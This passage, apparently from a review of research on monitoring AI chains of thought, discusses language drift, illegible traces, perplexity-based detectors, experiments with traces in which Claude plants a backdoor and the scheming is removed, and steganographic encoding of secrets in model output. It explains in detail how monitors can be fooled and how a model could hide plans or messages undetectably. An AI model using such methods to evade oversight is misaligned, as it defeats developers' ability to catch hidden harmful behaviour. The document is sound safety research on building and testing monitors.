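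Sullivan and Koller recognise that the drift may lie entirely in the answers. They reply that on problems people can't solve, a model that kept to typical human reasoning would have to give right answers after wrong arguments, so its words would no longer mean what they used to. But the model could also move towards correct and readable arguments that people rarely come up with. That is drift under the definition too, though a monitor would have no trouble with it. The preprint contains no experiment on the third theorem.

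The first theorem shows only that drift can happen. Sullivan and Koller suspect it does happen when a task is new to the model, because a model that has to discover new behaviour may also pick up new ways of writing. If the model can already do the task, training can simply make its existing behaviour more reliable.

They tested this on grade-school maths problems with three small models that had only been pretrained. They trained each model five times with supervised fine-tuning and five times with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-1.5B could already solve many of the problems but kept writing after answering, so much of what it learned was when to stop. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B could solve very few. Reinforcement learning raised Llama's accuracy from 8% to 23% and Gemma's from 3% to 12%. The starting accuracies count every correct answer, even if the model kept writing after it.

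To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller cut each chain of thought off at ten points and gave the truncated versions, without the question, to three other small models, which had to guess the first model's final answer. Their guesses were less accurate on the reinforcement-learning traces than on the supervised ones for Llama and Gemma, and about equally accurate for Qwen. The area between the two accuracy curves was −0.24 for Llama, −0.17 for Gemma and 0.02 for Qwen. This pattern fits the hypothesis, but three models and one dataset are weak evidence for it.

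The test also measures how early a trace reveals its answer, which isn't quite the same as how readable it is. Sullivan and Koller's printed examples from the reinforcement-learning runs are mostly easy to follow, though long-winded. In one, about a $100 visit to a dog groomer, the model writes "The total cost of the dog is $100." Another repeats "The number of" in sentence after sentence. Such formulaic text might well have lower surprisal under a predictor than normal prose, but Sullivan and Koller did not measure this. They also say that the drift in their models is much milder than in some frontier traces.

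Sullivan and Koller also had each model's five runs read one another's output. For Llama and Gemma, runs trained by reinforcement learning were worse at this than supervised runs. They infer that each run drifted in its own direction, and that a model might be unable to monitor another trained on the same data. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the supervised runs had all learned to copy the same examples. Still, if the inference is right, a developer who retrains a model should collect a new baseline even when the data and the starting point haven't changed.

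### How the same training can make it more predictable

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the opposite in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a Llama model on about 40,000 maths problems, rewarding correct answers. At intervals, they took fresh traces from the model in training and scored them with the base model, the version from before this training. The perplexity of the traces fell as training went on, so a developer using the base model as the predictor would have seen the reasoning become less surprising.

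This is partly because a model can learn only from attempts it makes, so training often reinforces common ways of reaching the right answer but hardly ever reinforces rare ones. The Qwen2.5-Math models, for example, could solve problems either by writing code or by reasoning in words. During training they gradually stopped writing code, even on a benchmark where code had originally been more accurate. They got more answers right on the first try, but after about 300 training steps they could solve fewer problems than the base model when both had 256 attempts at each problem.

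Many developers also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Lee and colleagues give the formula for the best solution under such a penalty:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Every correct trace gets the same boost. If the starting model was 400 times as likely to write a readable solution as a garbled one, and both are correct, the trained model will still be 400 times as likely to write the readable one.

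The two findings are compatible, partly because they use different measures. Sullivan and Koller's drift is large when a model stops writing things that people would write, whereas surprisal is large when a model writes things to which the predictor gave low probability. Suppose people solve a certain problem in style A 80% of the time and in style B 20% of the time, and the predictor assigns the same probabilities. The choice of style then carries an average of 0.72 bits of surprisal for human writers. A model that picks style A 99% of the time averages only 0.34 bits, but its drift is 0.62 bits, compared with 0 for a model that matches the human split. Nguyen and colleagues found that the trained model's new traces became more likely under the base model, while the base model's old traces became less likely under the trained one. If the base model stands in for human language, drift increased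 and surprisal decreased in the same training run.

The experiments also differed in ways that probably matter. The Qwen2.5-Math models could already solve many of their problems, and Sullivan and Koller expect little new language in that case. Nguyen and colleagues penalized their models for moving away from the base model, whereas Sullivan and Koller used DAPO, a training method that drops this penalty. Frontier developers train for much longer and on harder tasks than either group, so we can't safely infer from either result whether surprisal rises or falls in frontier models.

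### Strange passages in real traces

Some frontier models' chains of thought have become odd. OpenAI's o3 wrote "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in one chain of thought. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage from OpenAI's GPT-5 that the independent evaluator METR found. It includes lines such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", and has stray quotation marks where words should be. A predictor trained on ordinary text would almost certainly give these passages high surprisal, at least until it had seen the odd words a few times.

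Determining what the passages are is much harder. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* includes another strange o3 trace and leaves open whether it is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that o3's phrase is drift. The commenter's reasons are that repeating "disclaim" would serve no purpose in an efficient private language, and that nothing in training had pushed o3 to keep writing like a person. The repetition is only weak evidence of drift, though, because extra tokens can let a model do more computation regardless of their content.

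An experimenter with access to the model can test whether strange text affects its answer. Sullivan and Koller replaced each trace with one of similar length from a different question and measured how likely the model was to still give its original answer. The probability fell for all their models, so the content of the traces mattered. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily run this test on o3 or GPT-5.

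Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), the best-known study of the question, reported that several reasoning models lapsed into nonsense partway through otherwise valid reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary, removing the illegible parts considerably reduced performance, which suggests that the models were using text that people couldn't read.

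Some of this evidence has not held up. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist reran Jose's test of DeepSeek-R1. The test uses 100 graduate-level science questions with three attempts at each, and GPT-4o grades how illegible the reasoning is. Jose used a copy of R1 hosted by Targon, while nostalgebraist used one hosted by Novita.

| Host | Mean illegibility | Traces scoring 7 or more | Correct | Incorrect |
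| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targon (Jose) | 4.31 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (nostalgebraist) | 2.28 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The copy that wrote more legibly was also more accurate, so Targon's set-up was probably faulty. Jose replied that the rerun was "pretty convincing" and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He also said that GPT-4o had given some reasoning too high an illegibility score when it was merely hard to follow. He still thinks the results on whether models use their illegible text are interesting. Those for Qwen models may depend less on the host, he thinks, though he isn't confident of this. He added that illegible reasoning could help a model somewhat even if legible reasoning would help it more. The rerun doesn't rule this out, because nostalgebraist didn't test stopping the model when the nonsense begins.

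A surprise score would probably have flagged many of the Targon traces. The alarm would have been useful because the hosting was faulty. But a developer who collects baseline traces from one deployment and monitors another could mistake such a fault for coded reasoning.

### Where a baseline could come from

The developer could take the baseline from a different model that they trust, perhaps because it is too weak to hide reasoning effectively. The trusted model and the generator would attempt the same tasks, and the developer would look for generator traces that score unusually high by comparison. The difference in style that Yang and colleagues measured would confound this comparison. The developer could estimate that difference on harmless tasks and subtract it, but this assumes it stays the same on the tasks that matter.

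The other option is to use the generator's own traces from maths, coding and other domains where a program can check the answer. These traces have the right style, and the developer can discard those that lead to wrong answers. However, a right answer doesn't show that the trace contains the reasoning behind it, because a model that skips steps can also be right. A threshold based on algebra may also be wrong for a trace about how to reorganise a company's servers, where many more continuations are plausible.

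*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* raises the more basic objection that building a baseline is circular. To collect benign traces, a developer has to know which traces contain hidden messages, and a developer who knew that wouldn't need the baseline. The paper adds that normal reasoning varies so much between models and training methods that a baseline from one may not transfer to another.

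The circularity matters more when hidden reasoning is more common. If one baseline trace in 10,000 contains it, the threshold that the top 1% of traces exceed barely changes. The problem is much more serious if the generator has picked up a habit that affects every trace. A model that always writes "river" for 1 will also do so in the baseline, so its later traces will look normal. A baseline from another model could reveal the habit, but it would also flag harmless differences in style. Using both baselines covers more cases than using either alone, but neither can show that a trace is free of hidden reasoning.

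Deciding how often to update the baseline raises a similar problem. If a developer never updates it, false alarms will increase as the model's language drifts. Updating it after every round of training may gradually make a code look normal. It would be sensible to keep the old baselines and check new traces against them too.

### How many alarms would be real

Even with a good baseline, most alarms will be false if bad traces are rare. Suppose that 100 traces in a million contain hidden reasoning, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of the flagged traces are bad. In general,

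share of alarms that are real = b × c / [b × c + (1 − b) × f]

where b is the fraction of traces that are bad, c is the fraction of bad traces that the detector catches, and f is the fraction of ordinary traces that it flags. For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000. At the one in 740 of a three-standard-deviation threshold, about 6% of the alarms would be real if the detector still caught 90% of the bad traces.

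The detector in the example is still useful for choosing which traces to check. A flagged trace has about a 1 in 112 chance of being bad, compared with 1 in 10,000 for a random one. If a second check also caught 90% of bad traces and wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary ones, 81 of the 181 traces flagged by both checks would be bad. That calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the second check were a language model that flags clipped or drifted prose, it would tend to repeat the surprise score's errors.

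Scoring every trace first and grading only the flagged ones could save most of the computing time. Yang and colleagues took about one GPU-hour to score 5,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces with LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 12 GPU-hours to grade their quality with the larger Qwen-3-32B. At those rates, grading a million traces would take 2,400 GPU-hours. Scoring them all would take 200, and grading the 10,089 flagged ones would add about 24. These figures are only a rough guide, because grading quality is a different task from looking for hidden reasoning.

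Rarity is less of a problem when the change affects all of a model's traces, because the developer can then compare averages. Suppose training adds 0.01 nats to the mean surprisal of every trace, and traces vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. No single trace would stand out, but the average of 10,000 traces has a standard error of 0.001 nats, a tenth of the increase. The developer would still have to find the cause, which could be a new code, ordinary drift, a different mix of questions or a faulty host.

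## Detecting reasoning steps that were left out

Testing a detector of skipped steps requires traces whose missing parts are known. Ivanova and colleagues made such traces by deleting parts of complete ones. Their 2025 study tests the small-predictor idea more directly than the research on training data and machine-written text discussed above, but it used only one generator, one main predictor and one kind of task. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal to train models to reason in steps that a smaller model can predict inspired the work, which they did in a mentoring programme for AI safety research.

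### Making traces with known gaps

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote all the traces while solving interview-style programming problems from the APPS collection. It first solved 473 problems honestly, then attempted them again with an extra instruction to plant a backdoor by choosing a secret input for which the program would give a wrong answer. Ivanova and colleagues discarded the 158 traces from the second round in which Claude did not attempt the backdoor. They call the other 315 "scheming" traces, although Claude was only following instructions and had no reason to keep the plan out of its reasoning.

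They then removed text from the traces in two ways. For random cuts, they split each trace at its line breaks and removed each piece with a probability of 20%, 40% or 60%. For targeted cuts, they had Claude delete passages containing the terms "back door", "side task" or "secret task" from the scheming traces. Claude could cut only at the ends of sentences and could not reword what remained. This removed 26% of a trace on average, with an interquartile range of 12% to 48%. The resulting "scheming-removed" traces stand in for those of a model that plans a backdoor without writing about it.

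Ivanova and colleagues used QwQ-32B as the predictor to compute a perplexity for every trace, and compared this score with two other detectors. In the first, QwQ-32B guessed each sentence of the trace before seeing it. In the second, a plain monitor, the smaller model Qwen3-8B read the whole trace and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the trace skipped any reasoning.

### What raised the perplexity

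Random cuts raised average perplexity, and heavier cuts raised it more, as one would expect. Suppose for illustration that every line has 20 tokens, and that a line following a gap carries 5 extra nats of surprisal because the predictor lacks the line before it. If each line has a 20% chance of removal, about 20% of the surviving lines follow a gap, so the mean rises by 0.2 × 5 ÷ 20 = 0.05 nats per token. At removal rates of 40% and 60%, it rises by 0.10 and 0.15. A model that skipped a single step in a trace of 100 lines would raise the mean by only 0.0025 nats per token. Random cutting therefore tests for reasoning with gaps throughout, which is much easier to detect than a single missing step.

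Even with this advantage, the scores overlapped heavily. The average score rose in order across the eight sets (honest and scheming traces, each complete or cut at one of three rates), but individual traces varied so much that Ivanova and colleagues concluded that perplexity alone can't classify a trace. They suggest combining it with other methods or averaging it over many traces.

The scheming traces had a mean perplexity 20% higher than the honest ones. This is weak evidence about skipped steps, because nobody had removed anything from those traces. When Claude deleted the passages about the backdoor, average perplexity fell to between that of the honest and scheming sets. On this measure, a model that kept its plan to itself would look more normal than one that wrote it down, and an ordinary monitor can already catch the latter by reading its trace.

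The topic may explain much of the 20%. An honest solution to a programming exercise rarely mentions secret inputs, so sentences about them should surprise any predictor that hasn't been shown the extra instruction. Ivanova and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that scheming may be hard for small models to predict because they almost never manage to do it. Their comparison of scores with and without the prompt can't distinguish between these explanations, because neither version included the backdoor instruction. Two controls missing from the study would help. One is to show the predictor that instruction. If the gap then closed, the predictor had merely been missing the topic. The other is to use a harmless extra task, such as making the program print a greeting for one particular input.

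The scheming-removed traces could score higher than the honest ones because of gaps where passages were removed, but also because some scheming text remained. A sentence such as "if the input is 7919, return the wrong total" contains none of the three search terms, so Claude could have left it in. Ivanova and colleagues acknowledge that the editing may have been incomplete. They don't see this as a major flaw, since the first models to suppress their scheming might also do so imperfectly.

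The three detectors compare as follows.

| Traces to tell apart | Perplexity | Guessing the next sentence | Plain yes/no monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, complete or randomly cut | Better than the plain monitor at some thresholds | Nearly perfect | Says yes to 13% of complete traces and 31% of those cut at 20% |
| Scheming, complete or randomly cut | Much as in the row above | Perfect at the best threshold | Says yes to 52% of complete traces |
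| Honest or scheming-removed | Not much better than chance | AUC of 0.925 | Says yes to 13% of honest traces and about half of the others |

Perplexity did worst in the last row, which is the closest to the case that worries developers. The plain monitor flagged about half of the bad traces and 13% of the good ones, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.7. So directly asking a model with a quarter of QwQ-32B's parameters worked better than using the perplexity score.

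But the plain monitor probably wasn't detecting gaps. It flagged 52% of the complete scheming traces as having gaps, and deleting the scheming passages changed that figure by only 2 percentage points. It seems to have responded to something else about these traces, perhaps the leftovers or the awkwardness of doing two jobs at once. Its result on honest traces cut at 20%, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.59, is a fairer measure of how well it finds gaps.

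A commenter on the LessWrong post by Ivanova and colleagues asked whether some of the traces cut at 20% might have lost no lines. A five-line trace would have a 33% chance of losing none, and a detector that passed it would be wrongly marked as missing a gap. For a 20-line trace the chance is about 1%, so this matters only if many of the traces were very short.

### Why guessing the next sentence worked better

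In the more successful method, QwQ-32B received the problem and the first part of a trace, then wrote what it expected to come next. Claude read this guess along with the full trace and marked the guess correct if it captured the reasoning and intent of the real next sentence. Ivanova and colleagues repeated this for every sentence and used the share of correct guesses as the trace's score. A low score suggests that the trace left out reasoning steps.

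In the earlier apple problem, a good predictor would guess that the next sentence works out the price of one apple. If the trace goes straight to "She pays twelve dollars", the predictor loses the point because it wrote a step that the trace lacks. Unlike surprisal, the method can therefore work even if the predictor can do the division itself, as long as it would normally write the division down.

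The method also ignores differences in wording, which affect perplexity. If the predictor guesses "one apple is $2" and the trace has "each apple therefore costs two dollars", the guess is scored as fully correct, even though several of the actual tokens may have had low probabilities. Yang and colleagues' figures for eleven ordinary models showed how much wording alone can change a surprisal score. Removing this variation probably explains much of why the guessing method separated the sets so much better, although the study didn't test this.

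This method takes far more compute than perplexity, which needs only one forward pass. A trace of 100 sentences requires 100 guesses from the predictor and 100 judgements from a stronger model. Like an average over tokens, the method also dilutes rare gaps, so one skipped step among 100 sentences lowers the score by about one percentage point.

A detector with an AUC of 0.925 could still miss most scheming-removed traces at the low false-alarm rates that monitoring needs. If the scores of both sets followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of honest traces would catch about 39% of the scheming-removed ones, and one that wrongly flagged 0.1% would catch about 15%. The study is too small to check the second figure, because 0.1% of its 473 honest traces is less than half a trace.

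Ivanova and colleagues picked the threshold after seeing the scores. This affects the perfect separation of complete from cut scheming traces, but it didn't inflate the AUC, which covers all thresholds. They note that the threshold might not work on tasks other than APPS.

A bigger concern is that Claude wrote the traces, decided which ones contained scheming, deleted the incriminating passages and marked QwQ-32B's guesses. As judge, it also saw the whole trace. If it recognised signs of a backdoor plan, it might have marked guesses more harshly, and the score would partly measure Claude's ability to spot scheming. A judge may also be stricter or more lenient about reasoning in its own style. Repeating the marking with a different judge, or having people mark a sample of sentences, would show how much the use of Claude as judge affected the scores.

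### Deleting a step and never writing it

Deleting a line after the fact leaves different text from what a model would have written without that line. Let a be the text before a step, m the step itself and b the text after it. In the experiment, Claude wrote b with m in view, and the predictor scored b without m:

measured surprisal = −log q(b given a), with b drawn from p(b given a and m)

A model that does the step in its activations never writes m, so its b comes from p(b given a) rather than p(b given a and m). Both versions of b can depend on the content of m, but only a b written after m can depend on its wording. Suppose the deleted line was "Two dollars each; call this the unit price", and the next line is "Multiplying the unit price by six gives twelve." After the cut, "the unit price" appears without having been introduced. A model that had done the division internally would be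 more likely to write "Six apples cost twelve dollars", which skips a step but contains no unexplained term. The experiment rewards a detector for finding both skipped steps and unexplained terms.

The commenter on the LessWrong post predicted that reasoning a model deliberately leaves out would be harder to detect than deleted chunks, because a model careful enough not to mention something could also make sure the rest still made sense. Ivanova and colleagues likewise say that random cuts may be easier to detect than the omissions a scheming model would choose.

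Random cuts can also make detection harder than it would be in practice. Many lines in a trace restate the problem or introduce what comes next, and removing one makes the rest only slightly harder for the predictor to predict. Real skipped steps might carry more information. Ivanova and colleagues think the targeted cuts are probably more realistic but possibly too pessimistic.

The study also deleted lines without accounting for whether a model could skip them. Some of the deleted lines contained work that Claude could not have done without writing, so a real trace could not leave them out and still reach the right answer. Other lines contained work that both Claude and QwQ-32B could do internally, and leaving these out would barely raise surprisal. A skipped calculation noticeably raises token-level surprisal only if the generator can do it without writing and the predictor can't. Measuring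 that difference would require testing both models without written reasoning, which the study didn't do.

Ivanova and colleagues call their results inconclusive and say nobody should adopt the methods in their current state. They recommend trying other pairs of models, including a predictor not trained in reasoning.

*When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks for monitoring are too easy, because a language model can often solve them just by reading the chain of thought. It proposes five harder tasks with objective answers, which include predicting when a model will stop reasoning and detecting self-destructive behaviour. The openly scheming traces are similar to the easy benchmarks, since a reader only has to spot the words "secret task". The scheming-removed traces are closer to the harder tasks.

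### How much reasoning models can now skip

Models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, can do more without writing out their reasoning. Researchers call this ability no-CoT capability and measure it by making a model answer immediately and checking whether the answer is right.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models do better without written reasoning when their base model is better at predicting text, and that some changes to the architecture also help. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability, which is how well a model can shape its chain of thought when told to. OpenAI treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that chains of thought will become less reliable for monitoring as models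 grow more intelligent.

No-CoT capability, a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, is an imperfect proxy for omitted steps because a model may still write out steps it could skip. But when this capability is high, a developer can no longer assume that a hard step must appear in the trace.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models before their release and found the same trend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows. In the accompanying technical report, Taylor and colleagues say some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they expected.

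*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions, so watching only what a model does is a weaker substitute. It also found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. But length makes a missing step harder to detect with a perplexity score, because a single gap changes the score of a long trace less than that of a short one.

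Part of the increase in no-CoT capability may come from architecture. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI built its Astra model with "recurrent depth". A recurrent-depth model runs its text through some of the same layers more than once before it writes a token, so it does more consecutive steps of computation per token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but he didn't deny that it uses recurrence.

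If that figure is right, Astra still can't do very long chains of dependent steps without writing. But depth only sets an upper limit, and a model can learn to make better use of its layers, for example by recalling a result that an older model would have had to derive. This may partly explain why OpenAI reports that Astra has much wider abilities without a chain of thought.

This growth in ability has two opposite effects on the surprise score. If the generator improves and the predictor stays the same, more of the steps the generator skips will be too hard for the predictor, so a visible leap should cause more surprise. But a more capable model also makes such leaps for innocent reasons, much as a mathematician omits routine algebra. This raises the baseline too, making it harder to distinguish the leaps that hide something.

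### Two perplexities that are easy to confuse

The link between prediction and no-CoT capability has given "perplexity" a second meaning in the debate about monitoring. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026, LessWrong) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. Low perplexity is the bad sign in that argument, unlike in the study by Ivanova and colleagues, where high perplexity was. The two claims don't conflict, because they concern different models reading different text.

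| | Base model's own perplexity | Detector's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | A fixed collection kept out of training | One of the generator's traces |
| Model that gives the probabilities | The generator's base model | The predictor |
| A lower value suggests | More can happen without written reasoning | The trace looks more ordinary to the predictor |
| Property of | The model | The trace and the predictor together |

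The correlation may exist because human writing leaves out many steps, and a model has to fill them in to predict the text well, as Claude did with Texas in the Dallas example. Training that lowers perplexity rewards this. However, larger models tend to have both lower perplexity and more layers, so the correlation alone doesn't show how much comes from better prediction.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers use base-model perplexity as a common measure of progress and a basis for shared safety standards. OpenAI published perplexity figures for its own models alongside the proposal. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, but improve greatly from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. If the correlation between perplexity and no-CoT capability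 holds over this range, much of the recent growth in OpenAI's no-CoT capability came after Ivanova and colleagues ran their experiment.

Like surprisal scores for traces, these figures have the weakness of depending on the tokenizer and the choice of text. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little text to test on.

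A developer who replaces the predictor with a model that has lower perplexity on ordinary text can get a worse detector of skipped calculations, as the apple problem showed.

### When nothing seems to be missing

A hidden step may leave no gap in the trace, unlike the earlier cases, where a good enough detector might find one. Suppose a model is writing a login system and decides, without writing it down, to accept one extra password. Its trace might read, "I'll store the passwords as hashes. Then I'll write the comparison function and test it with a wrong password." An honest model could have written exactly the same text. The predictor would give every token the same probability in both cases, because it uses only the text to calculate them.

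The general point follows from the definition of a detector. If a model with a hidden plan writes each possible trace with the same probability as it would without the plan, then

p(trace given plan) = p(trace given no plan)

and every detector that reads only the trace has an AUC of exactly 0.5. This applies to perplexity, to guessing the next sentence and to the most capable monitor. A better predictor can't help, since there is no difference for it to find.

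In the apple problem, the final answer depends on the skipped step and has to appear in the trace. A decision about where to put a backdoor has to affect the code, but it doesn't have to affect any sentence of the reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues calculated perplexity over the reasoning alone, so a developer could extend the method by scoring the finished program as well. An unexplained comparison with a fixed password might then be surprising even though the trace was not. They warn that agents make this harder, because an agent can spread a flaw over several files that each look harmless, or keep part of a plan in long-term memory.

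Real models won't match their innocent traces perfectly, and how close they can come depends partly on controllability. In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but warned that this could break down if agents learned to reshape their reasoning when they knew someone was watching. AISI's December results suggest that models have since become better at reshaping their reasoning when told to. Neither source shows that a model can keep a predictor's surprisal at its normal level while hiding a plan.

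An experiment in which the model itself leaves out the reasoning could measure that directly. The commenter on the LessWrong post suggested choosing tasks that need some reasoning but are easy enough for a model to do in a single forward pass, then prompting it to hide that reasoning or giving it a reason to. Ivanova and colleagues propose limiting the number of reasoning tokens, or comparing a model's private notes with the reasoning it makes public. The first design is more practical than it was in 2025, because tests of no-CoT capability identify the problems that a given model can solve without writing out its reasoning. An experimenter could have the model solve those problems twice, once writing out every step and once leaving out a chosen step, and keep only the pairs with correct answers. The model would have written both traces itself, so the difference in surprisal between them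 would not come from breaks in the text left by an editor's cuts.

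## Detecting hidden messages and coded reasoning

Coded messages are often easier to detect than skipped steps, because a coded message is in the trace, where anyone who knows the code can read it, and a skipped step is missing. But the theory of steganography shows that some hidden messages don't change the statistics of the text at all, so no surprise score can detect them.

### When a hidden message is undetectable

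*A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) begins with the field's standard thought experiment, Gustavus Simmons's prisoners' problem of 1984. Two prisoners plan an escape by letter, and a warden reads every letter and stops the exchange if anything looks odd. When a model keeps a coded record in its chain of thought, the developer has the role of the warden and the model has the role of both prisoners, because it writes the record and later reads it.

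Christian Cachin gave the first information-theoretic definition of security for this problem in 1998. Let P be the distribution of innocent texts, and S the distribution of texts with a hidden message, taken over all the messages and keys the sender might use. The measure of security is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

D = Σ P(text) log [P(text) / S(text)]

where the sum runs over all possible texts. A scheme is perfectly secure if D is zero, which requires every text to be exactly as likely with a message as without one. Any rule the warden applies will then flag the same share of both kinds of text, so its AUC is 0.5, as with the silent plan in the login example.

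A small divergence also limits the warden. Suppose a detector flags a fraction f of innocent texts and a fraction c of those with messages. Sorting texts into two piles can't increase the divergence between them, so

f log (f / c) + (1 − f) log [(1 − f) / (1 − c)] ≤ D

If D is 0.1 bits for a whole trace and the detector flags 1% of innocent traces, it can catch at most about 10% of the hidden messages. If D is 2 bits, the maximum rises to 77%. Over 2,000 tokens, 2 bits is 0.001 bits per token, so a sender has to be extremely careful to stay hidden in a long trace. These limits assume a warden who knows both distributions exactly, so a developer with a small predictor and a few thousand baseline traces will do worse.

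Text can carry a hidden message without any change in its distribution because language models normally choose their tokens partly at random. An encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key, so a program can use it in place of the random numbers that normally determine those choices. Yan and colleagues list four published methods that leave the model's probabilities exactly unchanged at every token. On average, the output of such a method has the same surprisal as ordinary output under every predictor.

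In those methods, though, a program outside the model picks the tokens. A model writing its own chain of thought controls only the probabilities, and the sampling software picks the tokens. To record a message, the model has to make some tokens more likely depending on the message. Subtracting the generator's surprisal, as described earlier, could reveal this even if the text alone showed no sign of it. The practical problems are considerable even for a program. For example, the receiver has to cut the text into the same tokens as the sender. Yan and colleagues say that no method yet combines an unchanged distribution with error-free decoding and a small amount of computation.

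### How many bits the score leaves room for

Surprisal can't reveal a perfectly hidden message, but it does limit the length of one. Suppose the message is B random bits. The receiver must be able to tell 2ᴮ equally likely messages apart, so the text must vary enough to distinguish them, which means that its entropy is at least B bits. For a reader without the key, the entropy can only be higher. The earlier split of mean surprisal into entropy and divergence then gives

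bits in the message ≤ entropy of the text ≤ mean total surprisal

because the divergence is never negative. At 0.8 nats per token, a trace of 2,000 tokens has a total of 1,600 nats, or about 2,300 bits. That is enough for nine 256-bit encryption keys. The rough totals for the maths traces collected by Yang and colleagues would allow about 7,500 bits for GPT-OSS-20B and 14,400 for DeepSeek-R1.

These are upper limits, and a message could reach one only by determining every choice of wording in the trace. The inequality also applies to averages, so an individual trace can have a lower surprisal than its message has bits. Still, it gives developers a guarantee without requiring them to guess the code. If traces averaged 0.8 nats of surprisal per token and the developer cut them off after 220 tokens, the traces could not reliably carry a random 256-bit key. Few reasoning models would be very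 useful under that restriction. This is one reason developers are more interested in paraphrasing, which disrupts the wording that holds the message.

The limit is much less informative about hidden reasoning. A randomly chosen password is unpredictable to everyone, but a running total follows from numbers in the prompt, so it has no entropy once the prompt is given. A predictor that could do the sum and read the code would give each codeword a probability near 1, so the trace could contain any number of hidden steps with hardly any surprisal.

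Each total looks random to a predictor that can't do the sum. If the three possible values are equally common, the part of the text that records a total must therefore add at least log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of surprise on average. That is still very little. In the experiment by Schulz and colleagues, GPT-5.5 kept a record with 24 two-valued states in its knapsack packings. The record needed at most 24 bits, about 1% of the capacity of a 2,000-token trace.

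### How researchers have looked for hidden messages

Meng and colleagues published a perplexity-based detector of hidden messages in 2008, before large language models existed. Most methods for hiding messages at the time altered existing text by swapping synonyms, changing the spacing or rewording sentences. According to Yan and colleagues, such methods can hide little information, and their changes are vulnerable to statistical detection. Results from detecting them are now mainly of historical interest, because newer methods use a language model to write the entire text, so there is no altered original to notice.

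The survey counts 60 detection methods. The five that researchers use most often date from 2019 and 2020 and are small neural networks trained on labelled examples of ordinary and message-carrying text. The usual test material is film reviews, tweets and news. These networks suit someone who already knows which hiding method to expect, but a developer worried about a code that a model came up with during training has no labelled examples of it.

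Detectors built on large language models are recent, and the survey describes them as underexplored. It lists five detectors that would work with such models, four of which need further training. A high detection rate depends as much on the hiding method as on the detector, because the expected AUC is 0.5, no better than chance, against any method with zero divergence between ordinary text and text carrying a hidden message. Detection rates from earlier work therefore can't be applied to reasoning traces.

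### A leak hidden in a fine-tuned model's answers

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment. In its scenario, an attacker fine-tunes a model before a company installs it on a private network. When a prompt contains a secret, the model answers fluently, but its choice of words encodes the secret for an outsider who reads the answer and has the key. The steganography is in the model's answers, so the results apply to chains of thought only by analogy.

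The model had to encode each four-letter secret as 32 bits, one per token. An existing scheme assigned tokens to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule, and Westphal and colleagues trained simple classifiers that recovered its secrets perfectly. They then replaced the rule with one that depends on a secret random seed. This made the bits much harder to recover without the seed and, in most set-ups, made the code easier for the model to learn. In the best case, an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model encoded all 32 bits correctly for 78% of new secrets. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on far fewer examples, did so for 19%. A code learned on one style of prompt often failed on another.

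Training on the code also lowered the models' average scores on four general benchmarks by 9 to 33 percentage points, which a company would probably notice. When a quarter of the training data was ordinary instruction-following, most of the models lost only 3 to 12 points and still learned the code.

Westphal and colleagues argue that comparing output distributions is the wrong way to look for such a leak. All fine-tuning changes a model's probabilities, so a fine-tuned model will differ from its base version whether or not it uses a code. They generated text from the altered models and scored it with the base model. This is one of the few measurements of the surprisal of steganographic output from a language model. Perplexity rose, but they judged the rise to be within the range that heavy fine-tuning produces. They took that range from earlier work on fine-tuning, and a comparison with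 a harmless fine-tune of the same models would have been more convincing.

The paper also has a theorem about perplexity, which is easy to misread. If the code divides the vocabulary into n groups, each token carries log₂ n bits, and the theorem states that

perplexity ≥ 2^((n − 1) / n)

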